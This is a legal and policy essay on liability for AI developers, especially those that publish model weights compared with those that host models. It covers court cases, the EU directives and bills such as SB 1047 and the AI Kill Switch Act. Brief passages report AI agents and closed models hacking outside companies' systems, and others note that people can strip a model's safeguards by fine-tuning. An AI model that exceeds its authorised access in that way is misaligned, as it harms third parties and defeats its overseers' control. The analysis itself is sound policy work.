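Judges sometimes excuse sellers from a duty to guard against misuse. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check that their customers hold a valid driving licence, although some of those customers will drive badly. Courts have been much stricter about very dangerous things. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that someone who possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief taking it and using it to kill. A model that mostly helps people write emails is more like the car. One that can guide a novice through making a pathogen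 is more like the anthrax. Courts will find it harder to decide cases about a model that does both.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible that developers should owe no duty when they foreseeably enable misuse, but he does not settle how far that duty should extend. He accepts that courts may need to limit it so that developers can insure against liability and do not hold back useful models.

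A developer's inability to correct a published model can count against its decision to publish. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania court said a drug company's duty ranges from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to taking the drug off the market. A developer that hosts its model can take equivalent steps after release, but one that publishes the weights can only warn, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough to be permanently available. A plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have hosted the model for a while first to see what went wrong.

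A developer that shares a model selectively also has to choose its recipients carefully. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that decides a model is too dangerous for the public and gives one copy to an outside tester. Someone working for the tester steals the copy and uses it to harm people. If a proper background check would have revealed the threat, the victims could sue the company for negligence. A company that publishes its model to everyone has no recipients to vet, so victims would have to argue that it should not have published at all. Judges may be reluctant to send that argument to a jury when the model has many ordinary uses. If they regularly refused to, a careless private transfer would carry more legal risk than a careless publication, even though publication gives the model to far more people.

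Liability is least certain when a stranger has removed a model's safeguards. Suppose a developer trains its model not to defame people. Someone downloads it, trains that protection away and posts the altered version online, where it generates a false claim that an innocent person committed a crime. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability for AI, says it is much less clear that the victim should be able to sue the original developer. He concedes that allowing such claims might "seriously burden open-source AI development" and perhaps make it financially prohibitive.

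Ramakrishnan would let victims sue a developer that added no safeguards, but a developer whose safeguards others can easily remove may cause much the same harm. If courts always excused the second developer, a token safeguard would be enough to avoid liability, and developers would have no legal reason to build lasting ones. But never excusing it would make every developer that publishes its weights liable for what its most malicious user does.

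A jury could take a middle course by asking how likely it was that the safeguards would be removed, how much harm the unprotected model could do, and whether the developer could have used a sturdier method at reasonable cost, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This would be a release-responsibility rule that was stricter for more dangerous models. It would barely discourage the release of a small translation model, but would considerably discourage the release of a model with serious hacking skills. The cost of defending lawsuits might still deter a small developer that expected to win them.

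### Chatbot lawsuits and upstream suppliers

The suits that Ramakrishnan lists, against Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI, all concern chatbots that a company hosted, not models that somebody downloaded. The most useful one for open weights is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), because the plaintiff also sued a company further up the supply chain.

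Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters. He died by suicide about ten months later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. They left and started the company after Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

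The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. A court ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order decided only what Garcia could try to prove. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech under the First Amendment.

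Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker "substantially participates" in building the component into a finished product and that integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The Florida district court held that these allegations were enough. It contrasted them with an earlier case in which designing car seats in collaboration with Saturn had not made a company a substantial participant.

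In the passage closest to open weights, the court reasoned that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then she had not alleged that Google supplied a component. The court cited a case about drug companies whose labels generic manufacturers had copied. The drug companies had not supplied a component simply because someone else chose to use an identical label.

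An open-weight developer could cite this passage in its defence, but the comparison is imperfect. Google had refused to release LaMDA itself, so the material it had made public did not include the finished model. Someone who builds on published weights runs the same file the developer produced and uploaded for others to use, which is much closer to fitting a component than to copying a label. A court might therefore accept that the weights were a component and then ask whether they were defective when the developer published them. Merely publishing them would rarely amount to substantial participation in somebody else's app.

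The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies to proceed. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned of the dangers, and that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. The court distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court declined to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack by ISIS, partly because ISIS had used the same services as everyone else. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download resembles Twitter, but it begins to resemble Google if it helps a particular customer adapt and run them.

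On this reasoning, a developer that publishes a model reduces its exposure by staying away from those who use it. The economics of supervision has the same perverse incentive, since a developer that helped downstream users install safeguards would be more involved and might also learn more about their mistakes. However, the order is only a trial court's preliminary ruling. Google strongly disagreed with it, and *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, from ABC7 News, quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury or appeals court will decide Google's role.

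One later suit does name an open-weight model. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google, alleging that its AI tools had generated false statements about him, including that he had committed sexual assault and had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. His complaint covers Bard, Gemini and Gemma, a family of models whose weights Google publishes. In *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

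The ruling settles nothing about downloaded weights. Adams groups the tools as "Google AI" and describes Gemma as a chatbot that runs on Gemini. *Robby Starbuck Sues Google Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, reports that Google has pointed out that Gemma is an open model distinct from the Gemini app. That distinction may matter later in the case if any of the statements came from a copy that Google was not running.

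Adams's reasoning about fault shows what a host risks. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he sent Google's lawyers two letters in the summer of 2025, before the 22 statements in his claim appeared. Adams found it possible that the people responsible at Google knew about the falsehoods and did not correct them "even while they could do so". The developer of a downloaded model could receive the same letters and be unable to change the copy, so its failure to act would be much weaker evidence of fault. But a host can show users a warning that the model makes mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because there was evidence that users saw such warnings. A developer that releases its weights cannot make downstream apps display them.

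### Whether openness should earn an exemption

The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that no American law shields software from tort claims in general. Developers sometimes talk as if giving software away protected them from lawsuits, but they have relied largely on contracts in which users accept the software as it is. Such a licence may protect a developer from claims by a firm that downloads its model, but someone harmed by a hacker who used the model never agreed to the licence.

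Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that open models should get no special treatment. He traces the idea of special treatment to charitable immunity, an old doctrine, which he considers discredited, that protected charities from being sued for negligence. A hospital that treats poor patients for free does a great deal of good, but it should still have to take care when it operates on them. Choi likewise accepts that donating a model to the public may be generous and highly beneficial, but denies that this removes the ordinary reasons for requiring due care.

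Atkinson (2025, revised 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. Until January 2025, he was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models. He agrees that researchers benefit from a stable model they can inspect and use to reproduce results. But he finds little evidence that open models do more good for society than closed ones, and he disputes claims that they break up oligopolies or make AI democratic. Many of his legal complaints concern copyright, privacy and broken terms of service. These arise largely from how a developer gathers its training data, so they are weaker evidence about liability for what other people later do with the weights.

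He would make one exception, a safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, goes further and would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI to encourage more of it, while accepting that open release may increase misuse. Otherwise, Wu would keep fault-based liability as the general rule, and would not let providers automatically escape it because a user directly caused the harm.

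The two proposals would protect different developers. A university that published only its model's weights might qualify for Atkinson's safe harbour if it met his research conditions, but not for Wu's exemption, because the model would not be fully open. A group of volunteers that published the weights, code and data of a general-purpose chatbot might qualify for Wu's exemption but not Atkinson's safe harbour. Neither would give much protection to a company such as Meta, which publishes weights for strategic reasons and keeps its training data private. Wu's condition would give non-profits a reason to publish their data too, though this makes it easier for copyright owners to see whether their work is in it.

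Choi's position may be less hard on open developers than it sounds, because a court can consider the benefits of openness when it decides what reasonable care requires. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly for this reason. A jury could find that publishing a moderately risky model was reasonable because thousands of researchers needed it. However, an exemption lets a judge dismiss the suit early, while a standard of care may require expert witnesses and a trial, which a small non-profit might not be able to afford even if it won.

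How much this matters depends on how developers behave, which legal argument cannot measure. Ramakrishnan predicts that some claims could make open development prohibitively expensive, but he does not estimate how many suits there would be or what they would cost. His hypotheticals also assume facts that a real developer would not know in advance, such as that its testing was inadequate and that the victim can prove it. A company deciding whether to publish its weights has to guess at these, and may care more about revenue or its rivals. Because *Garcia* settled, the company does not even have a jury's figure for what an upstream supplier would owe.

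## Statutes and bills that tie duties to control

Legislators can settle points that judges have left open, such as whether software is a product and who is responsible for a modified copy. Some measures let an injured person sue for compensation. Others impose duties, such as publishing a safety plan, that only a public authority can enforce. Both kinds can affect a developer's decision to release weights. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a safety test without tracing an injury to a particular copy of the model, so such duties can affect open-weight developers even where a lawsuit would fail.

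### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved one day earlier. Member states must enact it in their own law and may not make the protection stronger or weaker. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The Directive lists software as a product, while in much of the United States it is still unsettled whether software is one. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, this covers an AI system whether people run it on a device or reach it through the cloud. The hospitalised user in the painkiller story could therefore bring a claim in both the hosted and the downloaded version.

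Control determines how long a company is liable for a product after supplying it. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it makes, authorises or consents to a modification or the addition of a component, or if it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else.

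Suppose a developer hosts its model, and an update in the second year causes the model to make errors about dosages. The developer controls the update, so it is liable for the defect. If it had published the weights and a downstream firm's retraining had caused the same errors, it could argue that the defect arose later, under another firm's control. Courts also judge a product by the safety people were entitled to expect when it left the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model has to meet current expectations for as long as it runs the model, while one that publishes the weights may only have to meet the expectations at release. These provisions work as a current-control rule and make publishing more attractive.

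An open-weight developer may keep control for longer than it expects. It can still post a corrected version after publication, so on a literal reading it remains able to supply updates, and a missing safety fix could count against it. The recitals excuse a manufacturer when the product's owner fails to install an update, so the developer would not be liable for fixes that users did not install.

Open licences expressly permit anyone to modify the model, and the Directive treats a modification that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" as within its control. A literal reading would make a commercial publisher liable for defects that strangers introduce by fine-tuning, which would be a very harsh release-responsibility rule. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it,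 but an open licence goes further by giving permission. Courts will probably still prefer a narrower reading, because the Directive has a separate rule for people who modify products outside the manufacturer's control, and that rule would rarely apply to open software if every open licence counted as control.

Under that separate rule, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A company that trained the safeguards out of a published model and sold the result would easily meet the hazard condition. But the more fully the original developer's risk assessment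 predicts that people will strip its safeguards, the weaker the case that doing so is a substantial modification. A careful developer would make that prediction, and so would find it harder to pass responsibility on than a careless one that predicted nothing.

Even a substantial modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product it did not affect. The original developer remains liable for defects that were present when it released the model. If both are liable, the victim can recover full compensation from either.

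A developer that publishes free and open-source software outside any commercial activity is not liable under the Directive. Posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial supply, and in principle neither do releases by non-profits. The exclusion does not apply if the developer charges a price or asks for personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A company can supply something commercially without charging for it, so a firm like Meta, which publishes models for strategic reasons, could hardly rely on the absence of a price. If a business builds a chatbot on a non-profit's weights, only the business is liable for defects in them. The exclusion makes free publication the safer choice for a non-profit that would have to charge for API access to pay its computing bills.

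The Directive also deals with some judgment-proof developers. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer that first placed the product on the EU market as well as the manufacturer. A European company that builds its business on a Chinese open model might count as such an importer. The rule gives the foreign developer little reason to be careful, but it gives commercial users in Europe a reason to prefer models whose makers can pay damages.

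The Directive also makes proof easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. In the worked example, this would narrow the gap between what victims can prove against a host and what they can prove against a publisher, although they would still have to identify the model. Much of the harm that people fear from open weights lies outside the Directive. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial loss does not count, so a hacked company or a woman who loses her savings to a fraudster would have to rely on other national law.

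### The AI Act's open-source exemptions and modification threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties and fines but gives victims no claim for compensation. It defines an open licence much as software developers do. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on FOSS* (2024) traces the definition to a recital on software, data and models that people can openly share and freely access, use, modify and redistribute. If providers of general-purpose models under such licences publish the weights and details of the model's architecture and use, they do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for downstream developers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A licence that excludes very large companies, as Meta's does, would probably not meet the definition.

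The exemption slightly rewards openness, but it doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of those models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents whether or not they publish the weights. The duties are the same in form, but a provider that publishes the weights has to find safeguards that still work when somebody else runs the model.

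In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anyone who exceeds that share takes on duties only for the modification.

Compute is a poor guide to how much danger a modification adds. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the AI Act's threshold, which is a third of the original training compute, so the person who does it will almost never become a provider. Under the Product Liability Directive, the test is whether the modification creates a hazard, so the same person can be liable if they supply the altered model commercially. Developers therefore face different rules under the two laws on who is responsible for a fine-tuned copy. The French consultancy inno3 has called for a single definition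 of "commercial activity" across the AI Act, the Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That would remove one inconsistency but leave the two tests for modification unchanged.

### SB 1047 and the predictions about it

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the largest models responsible for released weights, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, it would have required developers to adopt a written safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown." They would also have had to test for, and take reasonable care to prevent, "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage. Only the state could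 have enforced these duties, mainly through its attorney general, so the bill gave victims no new right to sue.

The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Early drafts worded the duty broadly enough to cover copies and derivatives of a model. The legislature later limited it to models and derivatives the developer controls, making it a current-control rule. A developer that had published its weights would have needed to be able to shut down only the copies it ran.

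The bill's treatment of derivatives, however, would have made developers responsible for models after release, under a standard of reasonable care. *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason before the Assembly vote, lists unmodified copies, copies modified after training, and copies combined with other software as derivatives. Developers would have had to guard against critical harms from all of these. Under amendments made in August 2024, anyone who spent at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model would have become responsible for the result. Removing safeguards costs far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the modifications that worried people most.

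Critics predicted that the bill would end or restrict open releases. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the bill would "shackle open-source development". Students and faculty at the University of California, with researchers from more than 20 other institutions, expected developers to put their models under restrictive licences, which would harm academic research. Miller (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products* that developers and their investors thought it unreasonable to hold people liable when they sought no profit and could not control what others did with their work. DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by Andrew Ng, published a letter, *California's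 Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, which argued that contributors without revenue could not pay for the lobbyists, auditors and lawyers that compliance would require.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, that small developers fell below the threshold, and that a person injured by a model could already sue under tort law. Supporters pointed to amendments made "in direct response to" the open-source community. In August the legislature changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to reasonable care, and dropped the threat of perjury charges that critics such as Reason had attacked.

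Wiener had the stronger argument about small developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open models of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half of the threshold. The critics' predictions were therefore about models that nobody had yet published. The critics also compared the bill with no regulation, although developers who hosted large models would have had to run the same tests and hire the same auditors. Only the duty concerning derivatives fell mainly on developers who published weights. The burden of that duty depended on what reasonable care means for a developer who knows that others will remove the safeguards. If a court had decided that reasonable care required a dangerous model to be hosted rather than published, the critics would have been right about that model.

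Newsom's veto left the predictions untested. He said he objected to the bill because it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored the settings in which people use models.

### American measures since 2025

In June 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) criticised Newsom's AI report for neglecting the public's ability to take companies to court. That autumn, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a report on each new frontier model, disclose serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek fines, but the law gives injured members of the public no new right to sue. According to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, most technology companies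 accepted the outcome.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar structure, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also included a release-responsibility duty, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that duty.

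Both laws apply to a frontier model whether its developer hosts it or publishes its weights, and neither makes the developer liable for harm the model later causes. They may still slightly favor publishing, because a host with millions of logged conversations will discover far more incidents that it must report than a publisher will.

Several proposals in Congress also rely on duties. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the Great American AI Act, a draft that would apply the state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers nationwide and enforce them with civil penalties and injunctions. In September 2026, senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic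 Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) added that the negotiators wanted a power to block models and would override state AI laws. That power matters most for open weights, since the government would have to use it before publication, whereas it can order a host to withdraw a model later.

The AI Kill Switch Act revives the dispute over SB 1047's shutdown duty. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed a serious cybersecurity incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) describes a requirement that companies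 maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. If this duty covers copies that other people run, no open-weight developer can comply, so it would amount to a ban on publishing weights. If it covers only copies the developer runs, publishing the weights ends the duty, which would reward developers for giving up the ability to shut a model down. Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because closed-weight models were already hacking other companies.

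Other proposals would let people sue. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes the bill as classifying AI systems as products and creating a federal claim for the harm they cause. Individuals and attorneys general could both bring cases. This is mostly a release-responsibility rule, because a developer would stay liable for defects in a model it had published. However, a deployer that substantially modified a system, or deliberately misused it, would take on the developer's liability.

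The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even over earlier harm or conduct. A host could respond by fixing or withdrawing its old models, but a developer that had published weights in 2024 could do neither. The new liability would come too late to affect that release, but it might deter future ones by showing developers that Congress can add liability to a model after publication. The bill would also bar foreign developers from deploying in the United States unless they named an agent to receive lawsuits. An injunction could keep such a developer from offering its service to Americans, but it could not remove weights that Americans had already downloaded.

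On 29 September 2026, the day before he chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems, Hawley announced a bill under which people could sue an AI company for designing a system recklessly and a user for deploying one recklessly. It would also apply criminal hacking penalties to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill. The division between design and deployment fits hosted models well. Publishing a model does not clearly belong to either category, so a court would have to decide whether releasing weights, knowing that strangers can remove their safeguards, is part of a reckless design. If it is not, the developer would be liable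 for how it built the model but not for publishing it.

Recklessness is also harder to prove than negligence, since it usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing tort and consumer-protection law could support claims, but he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for people.

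A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, who had also worked on the Great American AI Act, proposed a draft CLAIM Act. Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when the developers' agents cause harm. Third parties lose most from a rule that ends liability at publication, since they have no contract with anyone in the chain. An earlier discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Trump America AI Act, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. Misuse of published models is foreseeable, so that duty could easily cover the decision to publish.

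The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, has written a model bill for state legislatures. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and let courts hold several companies in the supply chain responsible for the full damages. It makes an exception where a third party has "substantially altered" the model. If fine-tuning away a safeguard counts as substantial alteration, developers would escape liability for a harm that publishing the weights makes more likely.

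| Measure | Status | Who can act on it | How it treats a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | Injured individuals | Release-responsibility for defects present at a commercial release, and mainly current-control for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Law | Regulators | Neither, with lighter duties for some open models |
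| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | California's attorney general | Release-responsibility for derivatives, current-control for shutdown |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Law | State authorities | Neither |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Department of Homeland Security | A ban on publishing or a current-control rule, depending on which copies it covers |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Individuals and attorneys general | Release-responsibility until a deployer substantially modifies or misuses the model |
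| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Bill | Civil claimants and prosecutors | Release-responsibility only if reckless design includes the choice to publish |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal for states | Injured people | Release-responsibility until someone substantially alters the model |

### Designing rules that do not favour hosting or publishing

A liability rule can be neutral in its wording, by treating hosting and open release alike, or in its effect, by leaving hosting's lead over open release unchanged. In the worked example, hosting causes 30 of harm and open release causes 50. Charging the developer for all of the harm is neutral in wording, but it widens hosting's lead from 20 to 40. To keep the lead at 20, the law would have to charge a publisher for only 60% of the harm (30 of 50), leaving the other 20 to fall on victims or somebody else. Legislators who think developers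 should take account of the harm they cause will prefer neutral wording and accept the push towards hosting. Those who think openness has large benefits that developers cannot collect may prefer neutral effects, or may pay for the benefits separately.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) proposes basing each actor's obligations on what it knows and controls, without exempting open developers. His main example is a 2025 California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages and pass them to apps. This suited Apple and Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain versions of the free Linux system may have no user accounts. Legislators revised the law to exempt those who distribute software under licences that let people copy, redistribute and modify it, while the companies with accounts and customers kept the duty.

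Age checks are a continuing task, so it makes sense to assign them to whoever runs the service, but liability for a dangerous model also concerns a single earlier act, its release. If a court considered only who had control at the moment of injury, Slater's principle would reward developers for giving up control. If it considered what each party could have done while it still had the power to act, the developer would answer for its testing and its decision to publish, and the downstream firm for its own changes and safeguards. The word "actual" is also risky, because a developer judged only on what it actually knew would benefit from not running tests. A standard of what the developer knew or should have known avoids this.

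California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, assumes that developers have control that open developers lack. The Act requires providers to build hidden markers into AI-generated images, video and audio, and to revoke the licence of anyone who removes the system's ability to add them. GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for amendments because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. A developer cannot comply and also use a standard open licence, so the duty discourages openness without making the developer's own work any safer. Putting the duty on the person who removes the marker would serve the same purpose and apply equally to hosted and published models.

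Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety protocols and transparency reports. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that OpenAI supported the bill. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) summary, a developer could also qualify by agreeing to EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A host and a publisher could meet these conditions equally well, but if catastrophes are more likely after open release, the shield would remove more expected liability from the publisher. The shield would make the choice between hosting and publishing roughly what it would be with no liability, and would leave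 victims of a careless release without compensation.

A tiered liability shield could limit that problem. A legislature might exempt small models with no dangerous abilities, require reasonable care in releasing the middle group, and require insurance or impose strict liability for models that could help cause a mass-casualty attack. The tiers would have to depend on what a model can do with its safeguards removed, because users of open weights can remove them. Testing only the safeguarded version would place a dangerous open model in the same tier as a well-monitored hosted one.

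The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would offer a narrower safe harbour by making developers immune from civil suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. In return, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, developers would have to publish documents that include a model card, a technical summary of the system's training data and evaluation methods. The U.S. Senate text preserves claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation and use outside professional work. The patient who asked the chatbot about painkillers would therefore keep her claim, but a doctor who relied on the same model might not be able to pass liability back to its developer.

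Publishing a model card takes about the same effort whether a developer hosts a model or releases its weights, so disclosure is a better condition for a safe harbour than monitoring users or keeping a shutdown switch. But if a hospital fine-tunes the model, its copy may behave very differently from the one the original developer documented, and doctors who read the original card would be misinformed. Under a workable version of the safe harbour, whoever fine-tuned the model would gain immunity only by publishing a card for the new version, and the original developer would keep its own immunity only for errors that its documented model would also have made.

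## Evidence from earlier technologies

Judges and legislators tied liability to control long before AI, first over online message boards and then over music sharing. Lawsuits over a failed medical device also targeted the company that had sold its raw material. The economic argument predicts that companies give up control when control makes them liable, and that they stop supplying a product when they remain liable after giving up control of it. These episodes test both predictions. How well each one applies to model weights depends on who could trace the harm, who could pay for it, and whether the supplier earned anything from the use that caused it.

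### Message boards with and without moderators

Before the web was widely known, CompuServe and Prodigy sold subscribers access to news, email and discussion boards. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a business sued over allegedly defamatory statements in a daily newsletter that an outside publisher posted on a CompuServe forum. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared. A federal judge in New York compared the company to a bookshop or a library, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book contained. CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements, so it won without a trial.

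Prodigy lost a similar argument four years later. An anonymous user of one of its boards had accused a brokerage firm of fraud, and the firm sued in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). Prodigy presented itself as a family service and had rules for posts, software that screened them for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete them. A New York state judge held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, liable for the accusation much as a newspaper would be. Under this ruling, a service that moderated its boards was in a worse legal position than one that did not.

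The judge rejected the worry that other services would respond by giving up control. He thought customers would pay for a moderated service and that this income would make up for the added liability. An AI developer makes the same comparison when it weighs hosting revenue against what a host might owe. Nobody learned whether the judge was right, because Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act nine months later. It stopped courts from treating online services as the publishers of their users' posts, and it separately protected services that removed material in good faith.

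Both companies were hosts, so these cases are better evidence about how closely a host will supervise than about whether it will publish weights. The brokerage could identify the service that had carried the accusation, and the service had money and earned subscription fees regardless of what its users wrote. A company that hosts a model is in much the same position. If courts treated its monitoring as grounds for liability, it could monitor less and still keep the weights on its servers. Section 230 removed the incentive to monitor less by protecting services whether or not they moderated, but it left people such as the brokers with a claim only against whoever wrote the post.

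### Napster and the networks without an index

Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described how it worked in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001). A user's program sent the names of her music files to Napster's servers, which added them to a central index. When someone else searched for one of those songs, the servers gave his computer the address of hers, and the song passed directly between the two machines without being stored by Napster.

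Napster's index still made it liable. Under copyright law, a company is vicariously liable for other people's infringement if it can supervise them and has a direct financial interest in what they do. Napster had reserved the right to close any account, and it could search its index for infringing songs. It charged users nothing, but its future revenue depended on attracting more of them with free music. The judges wrote that a company with the power to supervise its users must use it "to its fullest extent".

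The appeals judges also found Napster likely to be liable for knowingly helping its users to infringe, since a recording industry association had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files. They said an operator without such specific information would not be liable merely because its system made infringement possible. Ignorance therefore offered some legal protection, as Napster co-founder Sean Parker had seen when he wrote of a need to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were exchanging pirated music. The trial judge treated his note as evidence that Napster knew about the infringement.

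The trial court later ordered Napster to shut down until it could block every song that the record companies had reported. In *Rewinding Sony* (2005), Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recounts this and describes the appeals ruling as a roadmap for software designers who wanted to limit their liability. In his reading, they should stay out of the centre of the network and make sure they had no ability to police it.

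Several file-sharing companies gave up control over how people used their software. StreamCast distributed a program called Morpheus, which passed each search from one user's computer to the next. Grokster's program used ordinary users' machines as temporary indexes. Neither company ran a server that saw the searches or the files. Record companies and film studios sued both, and in 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the defendants because they could not supervise their users and did not know of particular infringements in time to stop them. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music piracy case in which a court shielded file-sharing companies. For a year, copyright law in the western United States came close to basing liability only on current control, and companies that had given up control benefited.

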